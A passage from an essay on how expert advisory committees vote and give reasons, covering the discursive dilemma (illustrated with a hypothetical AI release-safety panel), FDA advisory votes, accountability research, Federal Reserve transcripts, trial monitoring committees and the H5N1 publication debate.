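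This time the panel cannot explain a refusal. The developer will want to know what to fix before it applies again, but no single reason for failing the model had the support of most members.

A unanimous vote does not show that members share a reason. List and Pettit imagine a company whose workers own it and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. The purchase makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the workers can bear the loss of pay. If there are three workers and each doubts a different point, two of them accept each point, but all three vote against the purchase.

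### Why a better voting rule does not help

List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can avoid the dilemma if it meets three conditions that look modest. The rule must work for every combination of views that logical people might hold, count all members equally, and settle every proposition by the same method, using only the votes on that proposition. The group's own views must also be rational, meaning that the group takes a position on every proposition, never accepts both a proposition and its denial, and accepts whatever follows from what it accepts.

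The panel of D, E and F shows why these demands conflict. D and E believe that the model is too weak to do serious harm. D and F believe that the safeguards hold. E and F believe that these two claims are not both true. Each of the three statements has two supporters, so under a rule that treats all members and all statements alike, the panel must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the panel accepts none, it must reject the third statement and therefore hold that both claims are true, although it has accepted neither. List's formal proof extends the argument to any group of two or more.

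The theorem shows that every such rule fails for some combination of views, but not how often committees face the problem. Majority voting works well enough when the same members make up the majority on every ground. It also works when an odd number of members can be ordered from most to least worried so that the yes votes on each question are all at one end. The majority then always agrees with the member in the middle, whose views are consistent.

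Members A, B and C cannot line up in this way, because A and B are reassured by different things. Such differences seem more likely on a panel that mixes specialisms. Someone who tests what models can do may be confident about this model's limits but know little about filters, while the reverse may be true of a security engineer. A developer would presumably want both on its panel.

The proof also covers only yes-or-no judgements. It would not apply to experts who gave probabilities, but someone would still have to turn those probabilities into a decision on whether to release.

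### What each way out costs

One solution is to vote on the grounds and derive the conclusion from the results. The panel of A, B and C would then refuse the release, because most of its members think the model dangerous and most think the safeguards will fail. Its statement of reasons would be accurate, and a court applying *Artegodan* could trace the link from findings to conclusion. But two of the three members would think the panel had reached the wrong answer. The outcome is worse when both grounds are necessary. The panel of D, E and F would approve a release that only D considers acceptable, and the workers would give up a pay rise that all of them wanted to keep. A cautious developer could require a majority for the release as well as for the grounds, but this would lead to more refusals.

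Voting on grounds also gives power to whoever draws up the list of grounds. List and Pettit point out that no proposition is naturally a ground rather than a conclusion. An engineer who has watched a limited release go well for months may start by believing that the model is safe to release and infer that the safeguards are working. Members can also vote tactically. If B wants the release to go ahead, she only has to say that the model is too weak to do serious harm, because A's vote then gives that ground a majority.

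Alternatively, the panel can vote on the conclusion and publish each member's reasons. The release goes ahead, and readers can see how easily the majority could change. If someone finds a way round the safeguards a week later, B loses her only reason for approving, and the panel would probably refuse by two to one. The drawback is that the committee as a body has given no reasons. A court looking for "the actual path of reasoning", as the High Court of Australia did in *Wingfoot*, would find two paths that contradict each other. A decision-maker could also quote whichever member suited her.

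A single agreed text is the most useful outcome if discussion has led the members to agree on the reasons. If it has not, the text may hide their disagreement. A and B could both sign a sentence such as "given the model's limited abilities and its layered safeguards, the panel considers the risk acceptable", which seems to offer two reasons even though most of the panel rejects each of them. This is Mr Justice Sedley's worry about making a divided body look unanimous. Members who deliberate in public may feel extra pressure to accept the wording.

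The EU's scientific committees must publish minority opinions with the names of the members who hold them. Such an opinion would let C explain why neither ground convinces him, but it would also leave him exposed, which may deter the next dissenter. It would not show the main disagreement, which is between A and B, because both were in the majority and neither would write anything. Judges in many courts can write a concurring opinion, which supports the result for different reasons. A committee that wants to reveal a split like this one needs to allow concurring opinions as well.

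List and Pettit discuss two further options. A group can let one person, such as the chair, decide, which gives up equality among members. Or it can endorse only what a very large majority accepts. The majority needed to guarantee that the group never contradicts itself rises with the number of linked questions, from more than two-thirds for three questions to more than nine-tenths for ten. On the panel of A, B and C, no answer would get that much support, so the panel would have no view. That may be tolerable for a release that can wait, but it is little help to an official who has to decide on a drug.

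### How the FDA's committees vote

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its committees vote on a question and then asks each member for reasons. The committees consist mostly of outside medical and scientific experts, with some representatives of patients, consumers and industry, and the FDA may disregard their advice. FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends a uniform procedure in which all members vote at the same moment, and each then states and explains her vote for the record. FDA officials said that simultaneous voting would avoid any perception that members influence one another's votes.

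Peter Stein, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, thought the main purpose of voting was to get committee members to explain their views. He argued, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that "if you say no, you have to explain why it's no", and that the same applied to a yes. He was defending the vote against the FDA commissioner, Robert Califf, who wanted meetings to focus less on the result.

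FDA advisory committees are usually asked whether the agency should approve a drug and whether its benefits outweigh its risks (Harvard Gazette, 2025). Members can give the same answer to either question for incompatible reasons. In its notice about the voting guidance, the FDA reasoned that because all members vote on the same question, the results help it gauge a committee's "collective view". This is true of the committee's conclusion, but the FDA has to find the members' reasons in their discussion and explanations.

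A meeting on 30 April 2026 shows how much members' reasons can add to a vote count. The FDA's cancer committee voted six to three against camizestrant, AstraZeneca's drug for advanced breast cancer. Patients in the trial changed treatment as soon as a test detected a particular mutation, without waiting for the cancer to progress, and the FDA had asked whether this gave them a clinically meaningful benefit. McKenzie interviewed Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official who attended without a vote, for *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*. Singh recalled that members kept returning to the lack of proof that patients lived longer, although the FDA and the company had explained at the start that the trial could not be expected to show this. The discussion suggested that better survival data could have changed some votes, whereas AstraZeneca might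 have concluded from the count alone that the whole strategy of switching early had failed.

### How often the FDA follows the vote

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022, the agency had acted in line with 262 (88 per cent) of the 298 votes that the researchers could compare with its decisions. For new drugs, the rate of agreement depended on which way the committee had voted and how long the researchers gave the agency to act.

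| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA's position matched one year later | FDA's position matched by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The final column leaves out eight votes that the committees later replaced with new ones. It probably overstates how readily the FDA ignores negative votes. Drugs that were approved after a negative vote waited a median of 700 days, compared with 74 days after a positive one, and the company may have produced new evidence in that time. An earlier study of votes from 2008 to 2015, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), found that when the FDA disagreed with its advisers, it tended to be less willing than they were to approve new products.

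The more serious complaint is that the FDA seldom took the new evidence back to the committee. The members' recorded reasons matter in these cases. If they voted no because the trial was too short, and the company then ran a longer one, an outsider can judge whether the new trial answered the objection.

The approvals of two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, are clearer examples of the FDA overruling its advisers. In each case the FDA asked the committee whether approval should wait for the results of a trial. The committee voted to wait, but the FDA approved the drug before the results came in.

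A high rate of agreement between the committees and the FDA does not prove that the committees influence the agency's decisions. Daval and colleagues suggest that members may be predicting what the agency will do, or that the agency may set up meetings to favour the answer it wants. Their figures also compare only conclusions, so the FDA could approve a drug for reasons that most of the committee rejected and still be counted as agreeing with it.

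A committee's membership can also change from one meeting to the next. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covered 88 meetings and found a similar rate of agreement, 85 per cent. It also found that half of the 1,315 participants were temporary members. Someone who wants to know why a committee opposed a drug three years ago may be asking about people who have since left, and can find the answer only in the record.

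### Aducanumab

In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers on neurological drugs about aducanumab, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because they seemed bound to fail. A later analysis found that in one trial, Study 302, patients on the high dose declined more slowly than patients on a placebo. The other trial, Study 301, showed no such benefit.

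The FDA asked the committee about the grounds for approving the drug, not whether to approve it. The committee decided by eight votes to one, with two members uncertain, that Study 302 on its own was not strong evidence that the drug worked. It also voted ten to none, with one uncertain, against treating Study 302 as the main evidence in light of everything else. But five members voted that Biogen had strong evidence that the drug affected the underlying biology of the disease, while six were uncertain and nobody voted no.

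In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab through accelerated approval, which allows it to rely on a biological effect that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. In this case, the drug cleared amyloid plaques, which are deposits of protein in the brain. Three committee members resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, which cites the episode as a warning about overruling advisers without adequate justification.

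By voting on the grounds, the committee had given much more precise advice than a single yes or no. But the FDA never asked it to vote on whether clearing plaques was likely to help patients, which was the ground for the approval. Strictly speaking, then, the agency did not contradict any of the votes. If the committee had voted ten to none against approval itself, the FDA would have found it harder to approve the drug on a different ground. The separate votes did, however, let critics see exactly which step in the FDA's argument no adviser had endorsed. A committee that votes on grounds would do well to vote on the conclusion too. The FDA could also have gone back to the committee when the basis for approval changed.

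### What changed in 2025 and 2026

FDA committees had been meeting less often for years. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In April 2025 Marty Makary, the new commissioner, limited the role of drug-company employees as committee members. That September George Tidmarsh, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said he was considering an end to meetings on individual drugs, though he later seemed to back away from the idea. According to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, analysts at the bank Jefferies found that the agency had gone against three of that year's seven votes, compared with 16 per cent of votes from 2020 to 2024. It approved two drugs that committees had opposed and rejected one that a committee had supported, but seven votes are too few to establish a trend.

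The FDA held two "expert panels" in 2025, on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone treatment for menopause, which critics called one-sided. An agency can avoid the discursive dilemma by choosing people who already agree with one another, but it then learns very little from their agreement.

The camizestrant meeting in April 2026 ended a nine-month gap in meetings about drugs. On the same day, the committee voted seven to one in favor of another AstraZeneca application. Makary left in May, and his replacement, acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas, wanted more meetings, as BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms* reported. In June, the vaccine committee unanimously recommended Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over. This was the committee's first review of a new vaccine application since 2023, according to WKNO's *Key FDA committee unanimously recommends its first vaccine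 since 2023* (2026).

*An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides* (Semuels, 2026) describes two votes in July in which advisers went against the FDA's staff and recommended that specialist pharmacies be able to supply two peptides. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and these two are popular but have little scientific support. The count was eight to six with one abstention (RAPS, *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*). If one of the eight voted for a reason the other seven would reject, no single argument had the support of more than half of those voting.

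Six days later another committee voted nine to three against deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for a muscle-wasting disease. BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA’s return to reliability* reports that the FDA and the company disagreed during the meeting about which statistical plan to use and which measure of the patients' health mattered most. The vote count does not show which analysis each member had in mind.

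These changes affected whether the committees met and who sat on them. The voting procedure seems to have stayed the same, and the FDA still listed its 2008 guidance as final in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) had proposed a vote at every meeting that reviews a medical product. Consumer and industry representatives also wanted to keep the vote. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committees* reported calls for the FDA to explain its reasons when it departs from a committee's vote.

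On 30 September 2026 the FDA (2026) began a national campaign to recruit new committee members. Its leadership has since changed again. On 1 December, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported that some analysts now expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term.

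## Does having to give reasons make expert advice better?

The FDA's advisers voted separately on each of the grounds for approving aducanumab, so critics could point to the step in the agency's argument that no adviser had endorsed. The votes helped people outside the committee, but they don't prove that its members thought harder. Supporters of a duty to give reasons usually claim several benefits together, but any one of them could be real without the others.

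| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Experts who have to explain a conclusion check how they reached it | They reach the same conclusion, or a worse one, and only defend it better |
| Other people can find the experts' mistakes | Readers cannot tell good arguments from bad, or the experts' real argument differs from the published one |
| The people affected get fairer treatment | They could contest the result just as well without the reasons |
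| Later committees can build on earlier ones | Later committees ignore the old reasons, or inherit mistakes from them |
| Non-experts have grounds for trusting the advice | A good explanation wins their trust whether or not the advice is right |

### What the theorists claim

In his 1995 article *Giving Reasons*, the philosopher of law Frederick Schauer pointed out that a reason is more general than the conclusion it supports. If the committee advises against giving the heart drug to patients over eighty "because the trial included too few of them", the same reason applies to every other drug whose trial also included too few patients of that age. Giving a reason therefore commits a person, at least provisionally, to following it in later cases. If the committee recommends another drug with the same gap in its evidence a month later, it has to explain the difference or admit that it has changed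 its mind.

Schauer recognised that this commitment has a drawback. The committee has studied one drug and doesn't know what later applications will look like, so it may tie itself to a rule it would have rejected after seeing more cases. But the dispute over slimming pills suggests that the commitment is useful even when experts break it, because the reasons the European committee gave in 1996 made its later change of criterion easier to spot.

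The argument from fairness is less about getting the answer right. In *Reasoned Administration*, a comparison of ideas of good administration in the European Union and the United States, Mashaw (2007) argues that officials who use power over people without giving reasons treat them as objects, not as people who can reason for themselves. On this view, an official wrongs an applicant by refusing her a licence without explanation, even if the refusal is correct. In *Reason-Giving and Accountability*, Staszewski (2009) argues that a policy is democratically legitimate to the extent that officials support it with public-spirited explanations that free and equal citizens could reasonably accept, even if their interests differ.

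Both arguments are about officials who exercise power, but a committee that advises on a heart drug has no power over the patient. The arguments apply most clearly to a committee when the official adopts its conclusion and has no reasons of her own, as happened with the mine in Goa.

A statement of reasons might improve committee members' thinking even if it stays in their files, but it has to reach other people to serve fairness and trust. Kochan (2026) gives the example of the American Declaration of Independence. Congress sent copies to the state assemblies and military commanders and ordered that the text be read aloud at the head of the army, so that people could examine its case for leaving Britain.

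### Expecting to be asked why

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean expecting to have to justify oneself to someone. In a typical experiment, participants judge something such as a defendant's guilt, and the experimenters tell some of them beforehand that they will have to explain their answers. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this research and found that accountability reduced bias in some experiments, made no difference in others and increased it in the rest. The review did not combine the results into one effect size, which would have meant little when they were so mixed.

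Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it. It also helps if they don't know what their audience thinks, and if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how they reached their judgement. When people know the audience's view, many move towards it. Those who have already committed themselves to an opinion tend to look for arguments to defend it. Accountability can even do harm by making people so thorough that they give weight to irrelevant details.

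Real committees often meet only some of these conditions. Members of the EU medicines committee know before they start a review that they will have to give reasons. The Kearl panel had to explain its view of greenhouse gases more than a year after publishing its conclusion, and people are most likely to defend themselves when they have already committed to a conclusion. The new members of the American vaccine committee presumably had some idea of what the Health Secretary who appointed them thought about vaccines.

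Experienced professionals don't always behave as people do in the laboratory. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A committee that reports only to the agency that appointed it faces the same temptation. Publishing its reasons may help, because the manufacturer, the patients and the doctors will probably want different answers, and the committee can't please them all.

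### Explaining well and being right

An organisation can hold people to account for how they reached a judgement or for whether it turned out to be right. A duty to give reasons is a form of process accountability. Many psychologists have preferred process accountability because, in laboratory experiments, people who answered only for results became anxious, stuck to failing plans and thought less carefully. The chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews the research behind this preference and points out its blind spots.

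*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a much longer test. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people, nearly all of them graduates, estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test or a case of Ebola in the European Union. They could answer up to 137 questions, write justifications and revise their forecasts at any time. After the participants had received 90 minutes of training, the researchers randomly assigned them to different kinds of accountability.

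The outcome group knew it would be scored only on accuracy, and the process group knew it would be scored only on the quality of its forecasting methods. Half of the process score measured habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated the written justifications. A hybrid group received both scores, weighted equally.

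The researchers measured accuracy with Brier scores, which run from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong answer. Someone who always says fifty-fifty to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.277, the hybrid group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. On yes-or-no questions, the gap between the outcome and process groups is roughly the difference between always giving the right answer a probability of 63 per cent and always giving it 59 per cent. The effect is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. It was weaker among individual forecasters, and on one of the two measures of accuracy it was not statistically significant. But the outcome group's lead grew as the season went on, apparently because its members learned from their results.

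The evidence that accountability of any kind helps is weaker. In a side comparison, forecasters who were not accountable to anyone scored 0.411, and a group accountable for outcomes scored 0.282. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups were not well matched, because only one had received training, although training made little difference elsewhere in the experiment.

The process group was better at persuading other people. The outside forecasters read each group's justifications without seeing the accompanying forecasts, and could then revise their own forecasts. They did so after 10.6 per cent of readings for the process group, 9.9 per cent for the hybrid group and 8.2 per cent for the outcome group. Overall, 85 per cent of the revisions were improvements, and the average gain was about the same whichever group had written the justification.

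These revisions are good evidence that written reasons can pass knowledge from one expert to another, as a later committee needs an earlier one's reasons to do. But the same results cast doubt on the claim about trust, because of the three groups, the one whose explanations persuaded the most readers also made the least accurate forecasts. A patient who trusts a committee because it explains itself well may be trusting its skill at explaining rather than the accuracy of its advice.

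The experiment tested what happens when people are judged only on the quality of their process. All three groups could write justifications, so it did not compare giving reasons with withholding them. The hybrid group did nearly as well as the outcome group on accuracy and nearly as well as the process group on persuasion, so people who have to explain themselves don't seem to lose much of either if they also find out whether they were right.

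### When explaining makes a judgement worse

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste strawberry jams that experts had already rated. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. Among students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was 0.11. In a second experiment, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every feature of every course. Both groups made choices that matched expert opinion less closely than the choices of students who did neither.

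Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons draws people's attention to the wrong criteria, which they then use to choose. A student may like a jam for its flavour but find it easier to write about the lumps. Evaluating every feature causes a different problem, because it makes people's judgements more moderate and the options harder to tell apart.

Later experiments extended the finding to other tasks. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) asked people to choose a poster to take home, and those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later. Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine (1999) studied self-described basketball experts and found that those who analysed their reasons before predicting real games were less accurate. Predicting games is closer to a committee's work than rating jam is, because predictions can be checked against results. But neither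 experiment repeated the original jam study with more people, and its 49 students are too few to establish the size of the effect on jam ratings.

This research gives some support to Mr Justice Sedley's worry about judgements that are hard to put into words. The academics who rated the dental college's research were using a trained sense of quality, much like a jam taster's. If they had needed to justify each grade, they might have started counting publications, because a count is easy to defend.

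The worry applies less to the heart drug, because a conclusion about its risks ought to depend on evidence that people can describe, such as how many patients suffered liver damage and how soon it appeared. A cardiologist may still feel uneasy about the data without being able to say why. A committee that always ignored such unease would sometimes miss a real danger. It could instead record her unexplained unease so that someone else could look for the cause.

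The order of judging and explaining matters too. In these experiments people analysed their reasons before making a judgement. The FDA's advisers vote first and then explain, which may protect the vote from bad reasons that come easily to mind. But members then commit themselves publicly before explaining anything, and Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that this will incline them to defend their votes. A committee could reduce both problems by having members record a private first judgement, discuss their reasons and then vote, though none of these experiments tested that sequence.

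### The tapes at the Federal Reserve

Evidence from real experts is harder to get, because committees usually choose their own rules on openness. One exception is the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. When every seat is filled, it has seven governors in Washington and the presidents of twelve regional Reserve Banks, but only twelve of the 19 vote at any one time.

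Staff had taped meetings of the Federal Reserve's Open Market Committee since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had also transcribed the tapes and kept the transcripts. He had warned Congress that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", but the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to future meetings. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought the discussion was private with what they said when they knew it would eventually be published.

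Meade and Stasavage tested part of this prediction in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). They studied what members said in discussion as well as how they voted, because members often disagreed with Greenspan aloud and then voted with him. In 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997, members became less willing to voice dissent from Greenspan's proposals once they knew about the transcripts. Meade and Stasavage's 2004 working paper reported this for both the current interest rate and the committee's "bias", its indication of which way rates might move next.

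A fall in dissent is a bad sign if members were hiding their doubts. But they may have had fewer doubts, perhaps because the economy was easier to read in the mid-1990s. Comparing meetings before and after 1993 can't easily separate these explanations.

In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) looked for benefits of transparency as well as costs. They used software to count the words, questions and numbers in members' remarks and to identify the topics discussed. They also separated the two main parts of each meeting: one in which members presented assessments of the economy prepared in advance, and one in which Greenspan proposed a policy and the members responded.

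After 1993, members on average used 53 per cent more numbers when they assessed the economy. In the policy discussion, each said about 30 per cent more words but made 16 per cent fewer separate statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. The meetings seem to have become more like a series of prepared speeches, as Greenspan had feared. However, other changes over the same period could have contributed to these differences. The Federal Reserve also began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short remarks.

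Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. A newcomer has more of her reputation still to build, so publication should affect her more, while changes in the economy affect everyone. They estimated the difference between two members 20 years apart in experience. In the discussion of the economy, the newer member's use of numbers rose more than her colleague's, and the gap was about half the committee's earlier average. She also raised a wider range of topics, and both changes suggest better preparation.

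In the policy discussion, the same newcomer became quieter than her experienced colleague. The difference was about a third of the earlier average number of statements and half the earlier average number of questions. She also covered fewer topics and stayed closer to the ones her colleagues were discussing. Hansen and colleagues also estimated how likely each member's remarks were to contain no dissent, and for newcomers this likelihood rose by only 3.5 per cent.

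Both studies found that publication made some members more cautious about disagreeing, but they differ on whether the committee was worse off. Hansen and colleagues found that other members, particularly Greenspan, took up more of the topics that newer members had raised. They concluded that the gain from preparation was probably at least as large as the loss from conformity. But newer members' influence on what Greenspan discussed doesn't show that they were right about interest rates.

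### Did the committee make better recommendations?

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, a manuscript by Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), estimates how often a committee member would have recommended the correct policy if discussions had always been public, and if they had always been secret. The estimates are based on discussions from 1970 to 2008 and a statistical model of how members combine their information, their policy preferences and their concern for their reputations.

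Publishing members' remarks led to better recommendations overall. It improved them in recessions and made them worse in booms, but the committee faced recessions more often. The main reason for the improvement was that members held back their personal leanings towards higher or lower rates when they knew outsiders would read their remarks, because they wanted to seem competent and unbiased. Publication also made governors more inclined to go along with their colleagues, but made Reserve Bank presidents less inclined to do so.

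These results are the closest anyone in this debate has come to measuring the quality of a committee's advice. They depend heavily on the model used to infer the correct policy. The model also leaves out the extra preparation that Hansen and colleagues emphasise, because Iaryczower and colleagues think members with large staffs have enough information anyway.

The published discussions may not contain the whole argument. Calomiris (2020) reports that governors cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four of them after 1993. He thinks members negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. Greenspan had the chance to do this, since he visited the other governors individually in the week before each meeting to explain which way he was leaning. But private talks probably don't explain all the changes that Hansen and colleagues found. Their results became stronger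 when they looked only at the Reserve Bank presidents, who work in other cities and had fewer chances to meet him.

Much of the committee's disagreement stayed out of public view before 1993 too. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2025) studied transcripts of the committee's meetings from 1966 to 1990. UT Austin's summary of this research, *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), reports that members disagreed widely and persistently, though the committee often presented a united front, and that the chair had unusual power over the result. Members who seemed to differ in how much inflation they would tolerate often differed instead in how many jobs they expected to be lost in bringing inflation down.

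A vote count would not show that distinction, even though the distinction would determine what kind of answer an official owed her advisers under the D.C. Circuit's ruling on ozone.

### Transcripts are not statements of reasons

In 1993 the members of the Federal Reserve's committee learned that the public would read what each of them had said, including half-formed ideas and questions that sounded foolish. This was different from a duty to give reasons. A statement of reasons normally contains only the argument that the committee has decided to endorse, and it need not say who first proposed it. The European Central Bank long gave reasons without publishing its deliberations. In 2014 its president explained each decision at a press conference, but the bank published neither minutes nor transcripts of its policy meetings.

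A collective statement should discourage tentative questions less than a transcript does. It may also give members less reason to prepare, because no member's reputation depends on any particular paragraph. Named minority opinions are closer to a transcript, so the evidence from the Federal Reserve is more relevant to them. A new member who is nervous about disagreeing with the chair will find it harder if she has to publish her disagreement under her own name.

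### From forecasters and central bankers to safety committees

The evidence that outsiders can find experts' mistakes comes mainly from individual cases. In *Artegodan* and at Kearl, outsiders found the weak point in a committee's published reasoning. These cases show that outsiders can find mistakes but not how often they do, because nobody has a list of the mistakes that readers missed.

None of the studies described here measured whether people affected by advice were treated more fairly when advisers gave reasons. Support for that idea has to come from Mashaw's moral argument and cases such as *Wooder*, which do not depend on psychological evidence. The patient in *Wooder* had a claim to know why the second doctor agreed, even if having to explain makes doctors no more accurate.

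The claim that experts check their own thinking has been tested the most, but largely on people whose work differs from a safety committee's. The students had no training in judging jam and nothing at stake. Central bankers are a much closer match, since they are experts with reputations to protect and colleagues they will meet again. But unlike an advisory committee, they make the decision themselves, and they meet eight times a year to look at fresh figures on prices and jobs.

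The forecasters in Chang and colleagues' experiment found out within months whether they had been right. A reactor committee may never find out, because serious accidents are rare and a year without one is little evidence that its advice was sound. An ethics board that rejects a study never learns whether the study would have harmed anyone. It may therefore be impossible to hold such committees accountable for outcomes, even though this kind of accountability produced the most accurate forecasts in the experiment.

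A committee could partly make up for this by including predictions in its reasons. The heart-drug committee might write that it expects fewer than one patient in a thousand to suffer liver damage in the first year, and that blood tests will catch most cases early. If three in a thousand suffer damage, the members will learn that they underestimated the risk, and the official will know which part of their advice to question.

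## When should reasons be limited or withheld?

Few of the objections that critics raise to a duty to give reasons are objections to writing the reasons down. A committee can safely publish a prediction about liver damage from a heart drug once the drug is on sale, but publishing a similar statement during a trial could ruin the trial. Reasons can also help someone make a weapon, and they can expose the experts who wrote them to lawsuits. They also take time to write.

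### Reasons that would spoil a trial

The sponsor of a large clinical trial, usually a drug company or public agency, often appoints a data monitoring committee of doctors and at least one statistician. The committee examines the results as they come in, which few other people are allowed to do. It then recommends whether to continue, modify or stop the trial, under the good clinical practice guideline of the ICH, an international body that sets common standards for drug trials.

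Suppose that halfway through the heart drug's trial, 30 patients on the drug have died and 42 on the placebo. A gap of that size could easily be chance, so the committee recommends continuing. If the committee gives that reason, the doctors running the trial will know that the drug is ahead. Some may stop enrolling their sickest patients for fear that they will get the placebo, and patients who suspect they are on the placebo may drop out. The two groups may then differ in more than the drug they took, which would make it hard to be sure whether the drug saves lives.

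FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) also warns that a sponsor that has seen interim results cannot show that they had no influence on later changes to the trial. Trials can last for years, and a sponsor may have a good reason to change one midway, such as the results of another trial. In a trial of HA-1A, an antibody for sepsis, the company's vice-president for research attended the committee's closed session and saw results based on two-thirds of the data. After that, outsiders had reason to doubt any change the company made to the trial.

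When a data monitoring committee (DMC) wants no change to a trial, the FDA accepts a report to the sponsor that reads simply, "The DMC recommends that the study continue as designed." The wording needs to be equally uninformative every time. If the committee gave reasons only when the results were unremarkable, the sponsor would soon learn that a report without reasons meant the results were interesting.

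The committee still writes down its reasons. The FDA recommends dividing the minutes into two parts. The open part covers matters the sponsor may know about, such as recruitment. The closed part summarises the discussion of the comparative results and gives the reasons for the recommendation. The committee generally keeps this part to itself until the trial ends, after which the FDA may ask for the records.

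If the committee recommends a change, it should immediately give the sponsor clear and precise reasons, with only as much data as the sponsor needs to make a decision. Withholding the reasons would be dangerous. If the reason is that patients on the drug are having more heart attacks, for example, the sponsor has to investigate and may have to report the finding to the FDA and to the doctors in the trial.

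This is only guidance, so sponsors may use a different approach. FDA still listed it as final in September 2026. FDA's draft replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), had not taken effect by late July. According to a law firm's briefing, Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*, the draft keeps the separate minutes and the FDA's right to request them after the trial. The less specific ICH guideline says that such committees should "document their decisions", but that passage does not mention reasons.

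Under these rules, nobody outside the committee can check its reasoning while a correction could still help the patients. If the members misread an early pattern of liver damage, outsiders will find the mistake in the closed minutes too late. This risk is a good reason to choose members carefully, and the FDA advises sponsors to avoid people who enrol patients in the trial or have a financial stake in the result. It is a weaker reason to release interim results, because doing so could spoil the trial, and the volunteers would then have taken their risks for nothing.

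### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams of virologists reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human flu. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises it on biological research that others could misuse, whether and how the teams should publish.

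The board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never given such advice before. Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Official Statements* (2013) lists a statement by the board dated 31 January 2012. Two days later, The Hindu's *Lab-created H5N1 viruses removed natural barriers* (2012) reported that members had publicly explained their reasons for the first time.

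NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) also gives the reasons for the original advice. The experiments had shown that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, which had been uncertain and which health officials needed to know. But the papers contained enough detail for others to make such a virus. The board could give these reasons without revealing the details. A critic who had not seen the list of mutations could still argue that flu laboratories needed it to recognise a dangerous strain in the wild.

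In March 2012 the board changed its advice. The World Health Organization had held a meeting on the research in February, and both teams had since revised their papers. The board met in closed session for two days, questioned the researchers and heard a classified briefing from security officials. It then voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and twelve to six to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some scientific corrections.

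The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the data might improve surveillance of the virus, and that other countries might stop cooperating if the United States held back useful information. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's mutations did produce an airborne virus that was apparently as dangerous as the natural strain. They doubted that health officials could use the data soon, since existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. They also worried that looking for these mutations would distract from more important ones.

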